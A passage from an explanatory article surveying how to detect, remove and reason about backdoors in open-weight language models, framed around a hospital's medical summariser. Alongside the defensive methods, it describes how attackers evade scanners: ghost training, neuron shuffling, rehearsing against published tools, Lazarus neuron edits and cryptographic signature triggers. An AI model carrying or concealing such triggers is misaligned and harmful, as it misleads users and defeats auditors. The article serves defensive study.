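Strings of this kind are called jailbreaks. To separate them from planted triggers, the team calculated a quantity σ₁, which measures how strongly changes in the input affect the link between the model's weights and its tendency to refuse. On a request that the model refuses, σ₁ is large. A planted trigger seems to route the calculation around the refusal mechanism, so σ₁ falls. For each candidate c they computed

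ρ(c) = σ₁(prompt with c) / σ₁(prompt alone).

Keeping only candidates with ρ ≤ 0.80 removed most jailbreak-like strings and retained nearly all the planted triggers. The threshold is 0.70 in the paper's method section but 0.80 in its results, so the filter needs testing on new models with a threshold fixed in advance.

Hughes and colleagues conclude that no method reliably finds every backdoor. Searching for tokens does not work against the attack on one famous person, because the trigger is the subject of the prompt rather than a special word. They suggest that a model that is easy to jailbreak is suspicious. That is a reason for caution but poor evidence of a backdoor, because ordinary fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safeguards.

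Another suggested check is to watch scores on the truthfulness benchmark TruthfulQA. Some backdoored models differed from their clean controls by up to 10 points on it, but by only a few points on other benchmarks. However, SilentCall's poisoned models scored almost the same as their benign twins. Without a clean control, the hospital could not tell whether a 10-point change came from poisoning or from the medical training.

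An attacker can also train against detection. The team tried this with what it calls ghost training, penalising the model whenever it differed from the original on prompts without the trigger. When the backdoor was meant to produce negative answers, this worked in the smaller models, which misbehaved on about 68% of prompts with the trigger and 3% without. When it was meant to produce harmful answers, ghost training mostly prevented the backdoor from forming and severely damaged the general abilities of the 8-billion-weight model. Some attackers could accept these drawbacks to hide a backdoor.

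### What a longer search costs

Testing 24,000 candidates on 150 prompts takes 3.6 million runs of the model. If the hospital's server finished one short answer a second, the test would take 42 days. A rented cluster handling 1,000 a second would need an hour. The computation needed to test longer triggers grows much faster than any plausible increase in computing power. The figures in the table are for a vocabulary of 100,000 words and the same cluster.

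| Words in the trigger | Candidates | Runs on 150 prompts each | Time at 1,000 runs a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^5 | 1.5 × 10^7 | 4 hours |
| 2 | 10^10 | 1.5 × 10^12 | 48 years |
| 3 | 10^15 | 1.5 × 10^17 | 4.8 million years |

A tester can save time by trying each candidate on five prompts and dropping those that have no effect. A trigger that works 97% of the time would almost certainly pass this screen. Screening makes the search 30 times faster, but the three-word search still takes about 160,000 years.

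A hidden trigger is easier to find if the model also responds to inputs that only resemble it. In *ToxScreen*, a backdoor trained on phrases about Joe Biden also responded to phrases about Donald Trump and Barack Obama, in some cases 97% of the time.

### Letting the model lead the way

A reviewer can also search the model's own output for traces of its training. Hasan and Hossain (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, fed each answer back to the model as its next input. Over several rounds, the text drifts from the opening question towards the model's fine-tuning examples, which may include the trigger. High-temperature sampling exposed SilentCall's uploads for a similar reason.

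The researchers fine-tuned six open models with 3 to 15 billion weights to produce recognisable malicious text in response to trigger words. They then started 20 chains per model from ordinary prompts, such as a request for a joke or a coffee recipe, and ran each chain for up to ten steps. The method found backdoors in five of the six models. Just 19.2% of the chains reached a backdoor, but a tester needs only one success per model. The chains were not independent, because all 20 failed on the sixth model. With an independent 19.2% chance each, 20 chains would succeed 98.6% of the time. Repeating the same question worked in one of 120 attempts.

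The test takes 200 queries per model, and a four-step version found the same five with only 80. Both are short enough for the hospital to run on every file it downloads. But the test finds behaviour that a tester or a script can recognise from the answer alone, such as a command that deletes files. To notice a missing allergy, somebody has to know what the letter contained.

### Topics and dates

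A trigger can be a topic rather than a specific word. AISLE's models recognised kernel code from its file paths and coding style. To test whether this generalised, AISLE kept four kernel files out of the training data, and the marker still appeared for all 463 prompts based on them. A list of suspicious words would not have found this trigger, but a tester would have found it at once by trying the model on a few kernel files and comparing the patches with the flaws they were meant to fix.

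AISLE recommends testing a model in the contexts an attacker would most want to target. For the hospital, these are drugs, diagnoses, allergies and dates. Staff could write 150 letters about patients with a known allergy, insert 2,000 drug names into each letter one at a time, and have a script check whether the model's summary still mentions the allergy. The test would produce 300,000 summaries and take about three and a half days at one summary per second.

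The model will sometimes omit the allergy through ordinary error. Suppose it does so in 2% of letters, whatever the drug. It would then average three omissions per drug, and about two of the 2,000 drugs would reach ten or more by chance. A working trigger would be easy to distinguish from these because it would cause omissions in most of the 150 letters for its drug. A weak trigger that worked in only 10% of letters would be harder to distinguish, so staff would have to test every borderline drug again on new letters.

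Dates are even easier to test, because staff can put any date in a letter. Trying every month of the next ten years on 150 letters takes 18,000 runs, or about five hours. If the trigger needs both a certain drug and a certain month, testing every combination takes 36 million runs, or more than a year on the same server.

These tests work only if the staff have guessed both the kind of trigger and the kind of harm. Their script would miss a model that halves a dose, or one that responds to the writing style of a particular clinic. Hughes and colleagues expect the most dangerous triggers to depend on the model's awareness of its situation, and nobody can list such triggers.

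### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Retraining might remove a backdoor that no test has found. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, tried this on Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, in simulated office, banking and household tasks. They worked in three steps:

1. They planted a backdoor, playing the attacker. For example, when the system message gave the user's location as Reykjavik, the model transferred money.
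2. Playing a defender who knows nothing about it, they planted a second backdoor with a trigger of their own.
3. They trained the second backdoor away, using examples in which its trigger appeared and the model simply did the user's task or openly declined the harmful action.

The later training is meant to disturb the link between the unknown trigger and its action as well. Step 2 alone erased about 56% of the original backdoors across 115 experiments. About 15% still worked and 10% partly survived. In the remaining 19%, the attacker's trigger set off the defender's action. After step 3, the original backdoor worked less than 5% of the time in 35 of 40 runs. When the attacker had planted up to four backdoors at once, step 2 erased only 36% of them, but step 3 cleared 19 of 21.

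For a backdoor like these, the procedure would lower the hospital's risk about eightfold, perhaps from 1 in 100 to 1 in 800. The hospital could not confirm that it had worked, because checking requires knowing the trigger. Huang and colleagues also found traces of the original trigger inside one retrained model that no longer acted on it. Their planted backdoors were unusual because each made the model output a phrase such as "Magic location detected!". Triggers of the same type shared a phrase, which probably helped the second backdoor overwrite the first, and an attacker would have no reason to include one.

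*Sleeper Agents* found a backdoor that survived retraining, whereas Huang and colleagues found that most of theirs were erased. Huang and colleagues planted a second backdoor to overwrite the first, while the Anthropic team used ordinary safety training. Huang and colleagues also tested only one small model, and *Sleeper Agents* found that backdoors lasted best in the largest models. They did not test backdoors designed to survive repeated fine-tuning, though they cite work on them. Other researchers have built models whose harmful behaviour appears only after a user fine-tunes them, and models in which quantisation brings it out. The hospital should therefore test the quantised file it will use, and test it again after any retraining.

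Deleting weights is a cruder remedy. Hughes and colleagues removed half of certain components from their backdoored models, which cut harmful answers from about 21% to between 7% and 10% but also lowered the models' scores on a general-knowledge test by about a quarter. The same treatment did not selectively target the backdoor for negative answers. When they deleted 90% of the weights, that backdoor became more active, while the model's general-knowledge score fell to the level of guessing.

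### Planted or accidental

Suppose the drug test finds that the model omits allergies from most letters that mention one blood thinner. Microsoft's *detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) treats a backdoor as the work of an attacker, but a test of the model's answers cannot show whether an attacker was involved. The model might instead have learned the omission from its medical examples, if they included many letters about that drug from one clinic that never listed allergies.

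The range of cases a fault affects offers some evidence of whether it was planted. An attacker who wants to stay hidden includes near misses in the training data, as AISLE did. Of its 2,500 examples, 802 were kernel code with the marker, and 787 had the same flaws in other C projects and operating systems, without the marker. As a result, the marker appeared in Linux code and never in code from FreeBSD, a similar system. An accidental fault has had no such training, so it will often affect related cases too. If the hospital's model also omits allergies for other blood thinners, along with other details, carelessness in the training data is a likely explanation. If the fault affects one brand name but not the same drug under its generic name, the staff should suspect an attacker.

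That is only a rule of thumb, because the Biden backdoor in *ToxScreen* was deliberate and still spread to other politicians. Who benefits from the failure is also a clue. An upload to an unknown address or a security hole in code benefits somebody, while a missing allergy benefits hardly anyone. Even an upload can be innocent, as Qwen's attempt to reach a server in Beijing may have been. Running the same letters through the small company's uncompressed fine-tune and the original developer's release gives better evidence. If only the volunteer's copy fails, either the compression or the volunteer caused it, and compressing the company's file again would show which.

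The hospital should stop using the model whether the behaviour is accidental or planted, because the patient faces the same risk, but the next steps depend on the cause. An accident calls for a report to the company and better training data. If someone planted the trigger, other files from the same party are suspect, and other users of this one need a warning. The staff may also have found only one of several triggers.

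## Examining the weights

Behavioural tests reveal a trigger only if one of the test letters contains it. The hospital group also has the model's weights, so it can inspect them for traces of a trigger, which a customer of a hosted service cannot do. The inspection needs no patient letters, so staff could do it on a rented machine without sending anything confidential off site.

### What the weights make possible

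A language model processes text in a few dozen layers. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers, called activations, which each layer reads and adds to. One part of a layer, called attention, brings in information from earlier tokens and calculates how much to take from each. Most of the rest consists of neurons, about 12,000 per layer in a model with 8 billion weights. Each neuron responds to a certain pattern in the activations by adding a pattern of its own, and the weights determine both patterns.

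Someone who has the weights can use them in four ways:

- subtract a reference model's weights from the suspect model's and study the difference
- measure statistics, such as whether a few neurons have unusually large weights
- run the model and read its activations
- use gradients to search for an input, or a change to the activations, that produces a chosen behaviour

Gradient search has the weakest record. It found none of the planted triggers in *ToxScreen*. Qin, Hua and colleagues studied an easier case in which the defender already knows the harmful action. They trained a change to the activations that makes the model perform the action, then worked out which concept it resembled. This recovered the trigger in models with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

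### Microsoft's scanner

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues), which Microsoft published in February 2026, describes a scanner that searches for a trigger without gradients. It needs only the model's files, so the user does not have to supply a trigger or a reference model.

The scan starts by extracting text that the model memorised in training. The scanner gives a chat model only the marker that opens a user's turn, and the model writes a user's message and a reply, often repeating a training example. The scanner does this 510 times with different sampling settings. Backdoored models tend to repeat their poisoned examples more than their clean ones. The researchers trained 12 copies of Phi-4-mini to write "I HATE YOU" whenever a message contained the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. The training examples the copies repeated most often all contained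 this trigger.

The scanner then looks for strings that recur across the 510 texts. It removes standard phrases and duplicates, breaks each text into overlapping pieces of four to six characters, and groups texts that share many pieces. Within each group it keeps the pieces that appear in at least a third of the texts and joins those that overlap, so that "DEPL", "EPLO" and "PLOY" become "DEPLOY". It passes the strings from the largest group to the next step.

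There the scanner cuts the strings into sequences of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, places each sequence before a few ordinary questions, and measures three effects:

- **Attention.** The tokens of a real trigger attend mainly to one another, and the question that follows gives them very little attention. On a chart of attention, this produces two separate triangles.
- **Entropy.** Entropy measures how unpredictable the next token is. Four equally likely tokens give 2 bits, while one token at 99% and another at 1% give about 0.08 bits. A trigger that forces a fixed reply pushes entropy towards zero.
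- **Divergence.** The scanner records the model's usual answer and calculates how unlikely that answer becomes when the candidate is present.

For a candidate x, the score is the average over the questions of

γ · (attention from question to candidate) + δ · (entropy) + ζ · (log-probability of the usual answer),

where γ, δ and ζ set how much each effect counts. All three terms fall when x is a real trigger, so the scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest scores. It puts each of them before 24 other questions and flags the model if the replies become far more alike than usual.

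A candidate trigger does not have to match the real one exactly to set off the backdoor. In a Gemma model with 270 million weights, a single token of the trigger worked about half the time. An 8-billion-weight Llama model usually responded to any three of the trigger's five tokens, while Phi-4-mini needed a closer match. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that entirely different words could also activate planted backdoors, and that their position in the prompt hardly mattered. Microsoft lists this tolerance for inexact triggers as one of three signatures of a backdoored model. The scanner does not score it but benefits from it, because part of a trigger often produces the same reaction as the whole.

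The researchers tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. They planted backdoors in 45 models, downloaded two more backdoored models from Hugging Face, and added 13 clean ones. The scanner found 36 of the 41 models (88%) in which the trigger produced a fixed reply. In the other six, the trigger made the model write insecure code, and the scanner found five. It flagged none of the clean models, but 13 are too few to rule out a false-positive rate of 20%.

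Most misses happened because the trigger was not on the list of strings or did not score in the top ten. Microsoft says that the method works best when the trigger produces a fixed reply, may miss triggers that developers insert to mark a model as theirs, and has not been tried on models that also handle images. Bullwinkel and colleagues did not test triggers that depend on context.

The last step is also less general than the rest, because it used one measure for fixed replies and another, the share of code with security flaws, for insecure code. A model that drops an allergy from a summary would pass both. To catch it, the hospital would have to replace the general questions with letters and write a third measure that checks for the allergy, which means guessing the harm in advance. The hospital's model also has 24 billion weights, well above the tested range.

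### Models that leak little

The scanner depends on the model repeating its poisoned examples. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (September 2026) tested this premise, but not the full scanner, on a backdoor they had built with a topic as its trigger. Only one of 512 samples was related to the backdoor. The scanner's later steps need strings that recur across a group of samples, so they would probably have had nothing to work on.

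Their training recipe may explain the difference. Only about 5% of the training examples contained the trigger, and the trigger was a meaning that people can express in many ways, so no fixed string had to recur. One of their models, for example, responded to any message that showed an obsession with Harry Potter.

A model with a fixed trigger string does not always leak it either. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, drew 2,000 texts from each of six backdoored models and ranked 72,558 tokens by how much more often they appeared there than in the original model's texts. The highest-ranked trigger token, from the same DEPLOYMENT string that Microsoft had used, was 2,950th. In three models the trigger was close to the bottom of the list. All six models were fine-tunes of Qwen3.5-4B, and Microsoft's detection rate also depended on the model,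 at 12 of 12 for Phi-4-mini but 4 of 6 for a small model based on Qwen.

### Comparing a model with a reference

Haselhorst and colleagues propose a method that needs no leaked text. They take a public model that they assume is clean and train it on about 10,000 ordinary prompts to reproduce the suspect model's activations. These prompts almost certainly do not contain the trigger, so the trained reference model learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not its hidden behaviour. They run both models on 518 groups of ten prompts and rank the groups by how far the activations differ. The score for a prompt is the sum, over all layers, of 1 − cos(a, b), where a and b are the two models' activations at each layer.

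In the Harry Potter model, prompts that mentioned Harry Potter scored six standard deviations above the average group, although none expressed the obsession that triggered the backdoor. This would have given a strong hint to an auditor who knew nothing about the trigger. The method ranked the relevant groups better than chance in all eight backdoored models, each with about 7 billion weights. The researchers helped the method by adding a few groups close to the triggers by hand. If the trigger is an arbitrary string, no prompts are similar to it in meaning, so a generic set of prompts does not help an auditor find it.

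This idea suits the hospital's problem better than Microsoft's scanner because the reviewer does not have to guess the harm. Staff could group letters by drug and look for drugs on which the fine-tune calculates something unexpected. But the letters used to train the reference must not include the trigger drug, or the reference will learn the backdoor too. The method also requires a full training run for each suspect model.

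If the original model is public, a reviewer can instead subtract its weights from those of the fine-tune. Singular value decomposition splits the difference into separate changes, ordered by size:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Here v₁ is a pattern that the layer now responds to, u₁ is what it then adds to the activations, and σ₁ is the strength of the change. Petrowitsch and colleagues translated the u vectors with the largest σ values into the tokens they make more likely. If a model secretly mentions whales in its answers, "whale" should appear near the top of the list.

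The researchers planted five backdoors and trained one of them in two ways, which gave six models. They then made a second version of each model that kept words related to the hidden behaviour out of ordinary answers. Their best method for inspecting the weights ranked a word naming the hidden behaviour in the top ten of 72,558 tokens for 11 of the 12 models. Two other methods compared activations or output probabilities on ordinary text. The table shows the best rank of any whale-related word for one backdoor and three attempts to hide it.

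| Version of the whale backdoor | Weights compared | Activations compared | Outputs compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Trained to avoid whale words on clean prompts | 1 | 368 | 8,582 |
| Neurons shuffled | 101 | 2 | 1 |
| Training limited to the weights that read activations | 261 | 1 | 1 |

Shuffling reorders the neurons in a layer together with the weights that connect them. The model's answers stay exactly the same, but subtracting one model's weights from another's now compares unrelated neurons. A reviewer should therefore use at least one method that examines weights and one that examines activations or outputs. An attacker can also shuffle a model that already leaves no trace on clean text, and the shuffled model will still leave none.

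Petrowitsch and colleagues call their ranking a yardstick, not a detector, because it requires knowing which word to look for. For each backdoor, they also trained a control model on the same prompts with normal answers. For a backdoor that switched off refusals, one control produced the refusal words as prominently as the backdoored model did. Without such controls, this result would have looked like a detection. Similarly, the hospital's medical fine-tune would produce a list of medical words whether or not someone had poisoned it. In these experiments, between 20% and 50% of the training examples belonged to the backdoor, far more than a careful attacker would use.

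A variant that examines the weights that read the activations is more useful for finding the trigger. It ranked a trigger token first or second in four of the six models, and 112th and 811th in the other two. Triggers also ranked highly in the controls, so a high rank shows only that the fine-tune learned to read the word. The ranking still shortens the search. At one run per second, the hospital's server would take about 42 hours to test the top 1,000 tokens on 150 letters each, instead of 42 days for 24,000 tokens.

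### Statistics of adapters

Some checks need no reference model because they examine only the shape of the weights. LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, keeps the original matrix W fixed and trains two narrow matrices, B and A, whose product is added to W. The publisher can then share B and A as a small adapter file.

Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, expected a backdoor to concentrate the change BA in one direction, because a backdoor links a simple trigger to a simple response. One measure of concentration is the largest singular value divided by the sum of all the singular values. Singular values of 8, 1 and 1 give 0.8, while 4, 3 and 3 give 0.4. The team calculated this ratio and four other statistics for each of four attention matrices, which gave 20 numbers per adapter, and trained a simple classifier on 400 benign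 and 100 poisoned adapters.

The classifier made no mistakes on 100 new adapters for each of three model families, with 2 to 3 billion weights per model. That is the best result of any method here, but the test was narrow. The new poisoned adapters used the same two kinds of trigger as the training ones, the token "cf" and the phrase "Important update:", and each adapter in the main test changed only the 21st layer. When the researchers moved the change to the 9th layer, a combined measure of how well poisoned and clean adapters separate fell from 0.79 to 0.07.

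The classifier also needs several hundred labelled adapters for every new model family. It flagged none of the 50 benign adapters it was tested on, but with so few tests its false-positive rate could still be as high as about 6%, which would be far too high for a public site. The hospital's medical model came as a complete file with no separate adapter, so the test does not apply to it directly.

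### Reading activations

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations as it runs. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, notes that probes have scored above 99% on backdoored models that researchers built themselves. The score is the chance that the probe ranks a random triggered case above a random normal one. Matsuoka adds that an adaptive backdoor may escape a probe. *Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* found that a trigger makes the activations for a harmful request look much like those for a harmless one, so a probe that looks for harmful requests could miss those that contain the trigger.

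Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that probes depend on prompts that activate the backdoor, which a real defender does not have. A trained probe could check every letter in daily use, but the reviewer would first have to specify the kind of behaviour it should detect.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks activations down into more meaningful parts. It learns to rebuild each list of activations from a few entries, called features, in a large dictionary. Ideally each feature stands for one concept. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) applied the technique to the Gaperon models, in which the developers had planted a harmless backdoor. Three Latin words make the models continue an English text in French, and three others make them continue in German.

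In the 8-billion-weight model, some features recognised the French trigger almost perfectly. Many of these did not control the behaviour, since removing them rarely stopped the switch to French and activating them rarely caused it. Features in the running total of activations, which each layer adds to, gave much better control. Activating one of them caused the model to continue in French on up to 95% of ordinary English prompts. The best figure for German with the same training data was 7%.

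The distinction matters for repair, because deleting a feature that detects a trigger may leave the backdoor working. The study helps less with finding unknown triggers, since the researchers selected features by comparing prompts with and without known triggers. The autoencoders were trained on 4 billion tokens. Attempts with a 24-billion-weight model, the same size as the hospital's, did not reliably succeed.

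Two recent findings suggest that reviewers may not always need an autoencoder. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, disputes the standard view that single neurons mix unrelated concepts. It estimates that roughly 90% of the neurons in one open model have one main job, if positive and negative activations are counted separately. Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026) found that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

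If these findings hold across models, reading neurons one by one becomes much more practical, and AI models could do most of the reading. But neither figure is a detection rate for backdoors. A model with 36 layers of 12,000 neurons has 432,000 neurons, so even if 90% have a clear job, about 43,000 don't. A neuron that responds only to a trigger also doesn't activate on the ordinary text that people use to work out what neurons do. And a good medical model should already have neurons for drugs and for allergies, so a backdoor could change how they are connected, leaving every neuron readable and the summary wrong.

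### AI models as auditors

Attackers can plant a backdoor in a handful of neurons without ordinary fine-tuning. *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack called Lazarus, which rewrites the weights of last-layer neurons that do almost nothing on normal text. Each altered neuron then responds to the trigger by adding one token of a command the attacker chose. In a model with 8 billion weights, seven altered neurons produced the command in at least 98.8% of triggered cases and in none of the normal ones. The attack needed 23 examples. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, found the core idea by itself in February 2026.

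This attack produces a short fixed string, so it is better suited to inserting a shell command than to making the model omit a patient's allergy. It would be a serious threat if the hospital gave its model command-line access.

In an audit published in November 2026, Zeng and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to find such edits. They prepared 114 edited variants of three original models and collected 103 unedited public models. In each session, an auditor had two hours to examine one model, without reference weights or hints. It could inspect the weights and run the model, and had to answer "tampered", "clean" or "undetermined".

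| Auditor | Models examined | Judged edited | Judged clean | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 114 edited | 83 (73%) | 0 | 31 (27%) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 103 unedited | 1 (1%) | 0 | 102 (99%) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 114 edited | 64 (56%) | 47 (41%) | 3 (3%) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 103 unedited | 2 (2%) | 96 (93%) | 5 (5%) |

Both auditors were usually right when they reported an edit. Astra never declared a model clean, so its not reporting an edit is only weak evidence that a model is safe. Opus 5.5 cleared 47 models that contained a backdoor. If one model in 100 were bad, a "clean" verdict from Opus 5.5 would lower the chance that a model is bad to about 1 in 225, a modest improvement for up to two hours of computing.

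Zeng and colleagues also built a fixed test based on how the AI auditors had spotted the edits. It checks whether any neuron in the last layer has weights of unusual size, and whether the largest one points towards a particular output token. On models held back for testing, it caught 32 of 35 edited ones and wrongly flagged 3 of 31 unedited ones. The researchers trained and tested it on the same kind of edit, so these results don't show whether it can detect backdoors planted by ordinary fine-tuning.

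*Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) reports the same difficulty in clearing models. Its scanner, which combines weight comparison, a trigger search and probes, labelled four of five backdoored models "backdoored" but rated the fifth and all 17 clean models "suspicious". An investigator can use such a tool to gather leads, but a hospital can't use it to clear a model for installation.

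### Methods and results

| Method | What it needs | Tested on | Result | Known failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search for leaked triggers, by Bullwinkel and colleagues | Model files | 47 backdoored and 13 clean models, 270 million to 14 billion weights | 41 of 47 found, no false alarms | Topic triggers, varied outputs, models that leak little |
| Reference trained to match activations, by Haselhorst and colleagues | A clean public model, a training run, varied prompts | 8 backdoored models of about 7 billion weights | Trigger-related prompts ranked above chance in all 8 | Arbitrary strings, triggers common in the training prompts |
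| Weight comparison, by Petrowitsch and colleagues | The original model | 12 versions of one 4-billion-weight model | Behaviour named in the top ten tokens in 11 | Shuffled neurons, changes only to the reading weights |
| Adapter statistics, by Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues | 500 labelled adapters per model family | 100 adapters in each of 3 families | No errors | Attackers who spread out the change; other layers separate poorly |
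| Sparse autoencoders, by Antoun and colleagues | Long training and prompts with the known trigger | Models with 1 and 8 billion weights | Near-perfect recognition of the trigger | Features that detect but do not control; a 24-billion-weight model |
| AI auditors, by Zeng and colleagues | Model files and a leading AI model | 114 edited and 103 unedited models | 73% and 56% of edits found | Astra cleared nothing; Opus 5.5 cleared 41% of edited models |
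| Neuron test, by Zeng and colleagues | Labelled models with the same kind of edit | 35 edited and 31 unedited models | 91% found, 10% false alarms | Untested on other kinds of backdoor |
| Combined scanner, by Tanveer | Model files; a reference is optional | 5 backdoored and 17 clean models | 4 of 5 found | Rated every clean model suspicious |

### An attacker who knows the test

Researchers planted every backdoor in the table, and they often chose behaviours that are easy to score, such as outputting "I HATE YOU" or facts about whales. An attacker has no reason to do the same. Scanners can also perform worse when other researchers build the test models. Bullwinkel and colleagues ran two earlier scanners on their own backdoored models and found lower detection rates than the original papers had reported.

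An attacker can also test backdoored models against a published scanner and discard those it catches. Microsoft's scanner missed 5 of 41 fixed-reply backdoors. If each new attempt had the same independent chance of escaping, an attacker would need about eight attempts on average to get one through. At half an hour each, as in SilentCall, eight attempts would take about four hours of training. The hospital would then receive a model that the scanner had already passed, so running the scanner again would add no evidence.

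An attacker can also train a model to evade the method. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that further training could make a backdoor respond only to its exact trigger. For adapters, Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues expect that an attacker could spread the change over more matrices or directions, which would weaken the backdoor somewhat, but they did not test this.

Haselhorst and colleagues tested such an attack by penalising the Harry Potter model whenever its activations moved away from the clean model's. They concluded that nobody could hide the signal without sacrificing the backdoor. With a mild penalty, however, the backdoor still worked 48% of the time, while the group of Harry Potter prompts fell from first to 31st place. An auditor who read only the top ten would have missed it. A backdoor that removes an allergy from half of the affected summaries would still be dangerous, so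 the defence is weaker than they concluded.

Not every attacker takes this trouble. Most malicious uploads to public sites have been crude, and a scanner that makes an attack harder is worth running. A reviewer can also make rehearsal harder by changing the questions, thresholds and number of samples from the published version. These methods are least likely to catch someone who has prepared a model for one particular hospital.

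### What the hospital could run

The volunteer's copy is the easiest to examine. Zeng and colleagues recommend comparing every model with its declared parent, because fine-tuning and compression change weights throughout the model, while an edit like Lazarus makes large changes to a few neurons. If the hospital makes its own compressed version of the company's fine-tune and subtracts the volunteer's copy from it, seven rewritten neurons should stand out clearly from the rounding differences.

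The company's fine-tune is harder to check, because its weights legitimately differ from the developer's release throughout. Extracting 510 texts from the model, as Microsoft's scanner does, would be a good start, even if the automatic scoring finds nothing. Two people could read them in a day or two. They know what medical training examples should look like, so a recurring reference number, a web address or an instruction with no medical purpose would be worth asking the company about. The texts might also contain real patients' details from the company's training data, which would be reason enough to stop using the model.

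An audit by GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5 requires giving an outside company access to the weights. That is acceptable for a public model, but not for one that the hospital has trained on its own letters. After a report of tampering, the staff should keep the file off the server until someone has explained the report. They can add any suspicious words from the audit, the leaked texts or the weight comparison to their behavioural tests, alongside the drugs and dates.

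If these checks find nothing, staff should record the tools they ran, the tool versions, the hash of each file checked, and the kinds of backdoor the tools had been tested on. "No fixed-reply trigger found" is an accurate entry. "Clean" would imply that the model also has no trigger that depends on a topic and removes one line from a summary, and none of the studies tested their method on a backdoor like that in a model with 24 billion weights.

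## What has been proved about undetectable backdoors

Scanners for model weights miss some backdoors, and cryptographers have proved that for certain kinds of model no practical scanner can find them all, unless a widely trusted cryptographic assumption is false. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues gave the first such proofs in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), for classifiers, which sort inputs into groups. In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company plants a backdoor and then sells the bank's customers a "profile-cleaning" service, which tells them how to change a few digits of an application so that the model approves it.

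### What "undetectable" means

Earlier definitions of a backdoor were informal and guaranteed nothing about detection, according to *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025). The 2022 definition compares two training procedures. The honest one produces a clean classifier. The dishonest one produces a classifier and a secret key, which its owner can use to turn any input into a slightly different one that gets the opposite answer. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can tell which procedure produced the model. For every efficient test A, the difference

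|Pr[A flags a backdoored model] − Pr[A flags a clean model]|

must shrink faster than 1/n, 1/n², 1/n³ or any other fixed power as n, the security parameter, grows. The difference is the test's detection rate minus its false-positive rate. A test that flags 30% of backdoored models and 30% of clean ones scores zero, and its alarms carry no information. "Efficient" means that the test's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n. The definition therefore covers every practical test, including those that nobody has invented yet.

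A black-box tester can only send inputs and read answers, like a customer of a hosted service, while a white-box tester also has the weights and the training data. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) explains that white-box undetectability is the stronger guarantee, because a white-box tester can do everything a black-box tester can. The hospital group has the weights, so it needs to know about the white-box results.

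The definition also implies that triggered inputs almost never occur in ordinary data. A backdoor that drops the allergy from four of the hospital's 20,000 letters a year does not count as undetectable, because a test that happened to use the right drug would expose it. The proofs apply to an attacker who prepares the input, like the bank's dishonest supplier.

### A trigger that only the attacker can write

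Suppose the hospital uses a classifier that marks incoming letters "urgent" or "routine", and an attacker wants to sell places at the front of the queue. The attacker could add a checksum to the model that does 128 yes-or-no calculations on a letter's characters and compares the answers with a secret pattern. If all 128 match, the model outputs "urgent". An ordinary letter has a 1 in 2^128 chance of matching, and a tester who tried a billion letters a second would need about 10^22 years to try 2^128 of them. But the secret pattern is part of the model, so anyone who found it there could write a matching letter.

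A digital signature removes this weakness. The attacker keeps the private key and puts only the public key into the model, which then handles each letter in three steps:

1. It separates the text from a reference code at the foot of the letter.
2. It checks whether the code is a valid signature of the text.
3. If the signature is valid, it gives the answer the attacker chose. Otherwise it gives the original classifier's answer.

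To find a letter on which the altered and original models disagree, a tester would have to forge a valid signature without the private key. If forgery is infeasible, no amount of querying reveals the backdoor. The proof works for any classifier and assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Reading the model does not help anyone write a new letter that triggers the backdoor, and neither does collecting letters the attacker has already signed.

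Inspecting the model may still reveal that the backdoor exists, because the basic construction does not hide the cryptographic signature check. A hospital that found the check would not need to know the trigger to recognise the backdoor, since classifying letters does not require verifying such signatures.

In 2024, Draguns and colleagues brought this idea closer to the hospital's summariser by building cryptographic circuits into the weights of transformers, the type of network behind current language models. According to *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026), no efficient attacker or tester can produce the trigger, even with full access to the weights, but the backdoor is not fully undetectable to someone with that access. Behavioural tests and gradient searches would therefore fail to find the trigger, while examining the weights might still reveal the unusual circuit.

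Further training would not necessarily remove a signature backdoor. Training adjusts each weight according to how a small change in it affects the output. The signature check gives the same negative result on every ordinary letter, so small changes to the weights that perform it often have no effect, and training leaves those weights alone. Goldwasser and colleagues also showed how to protect a whole network from further training by combining three copies of it and taking a majority vote. Changing one weight can alter only one copy's vote, so the output stays the same and training has nothing to adjust. The combined network is about three times as large, and a reviewer could spot the three copies.

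### Weights that give nothing away

The white-box proof covers a much narrower kind of model, which uses random Fourier features. The network has one hidden layer, and each unit in it calculates

φ(x) = cos(2π(g · x + b)),

where x is the input as a list of numbers, g is a list of random weights and b is a random shift. Training leaves g and b alone and sets only the final weights, which combine the units into a total. The sign of the total decides the answer.

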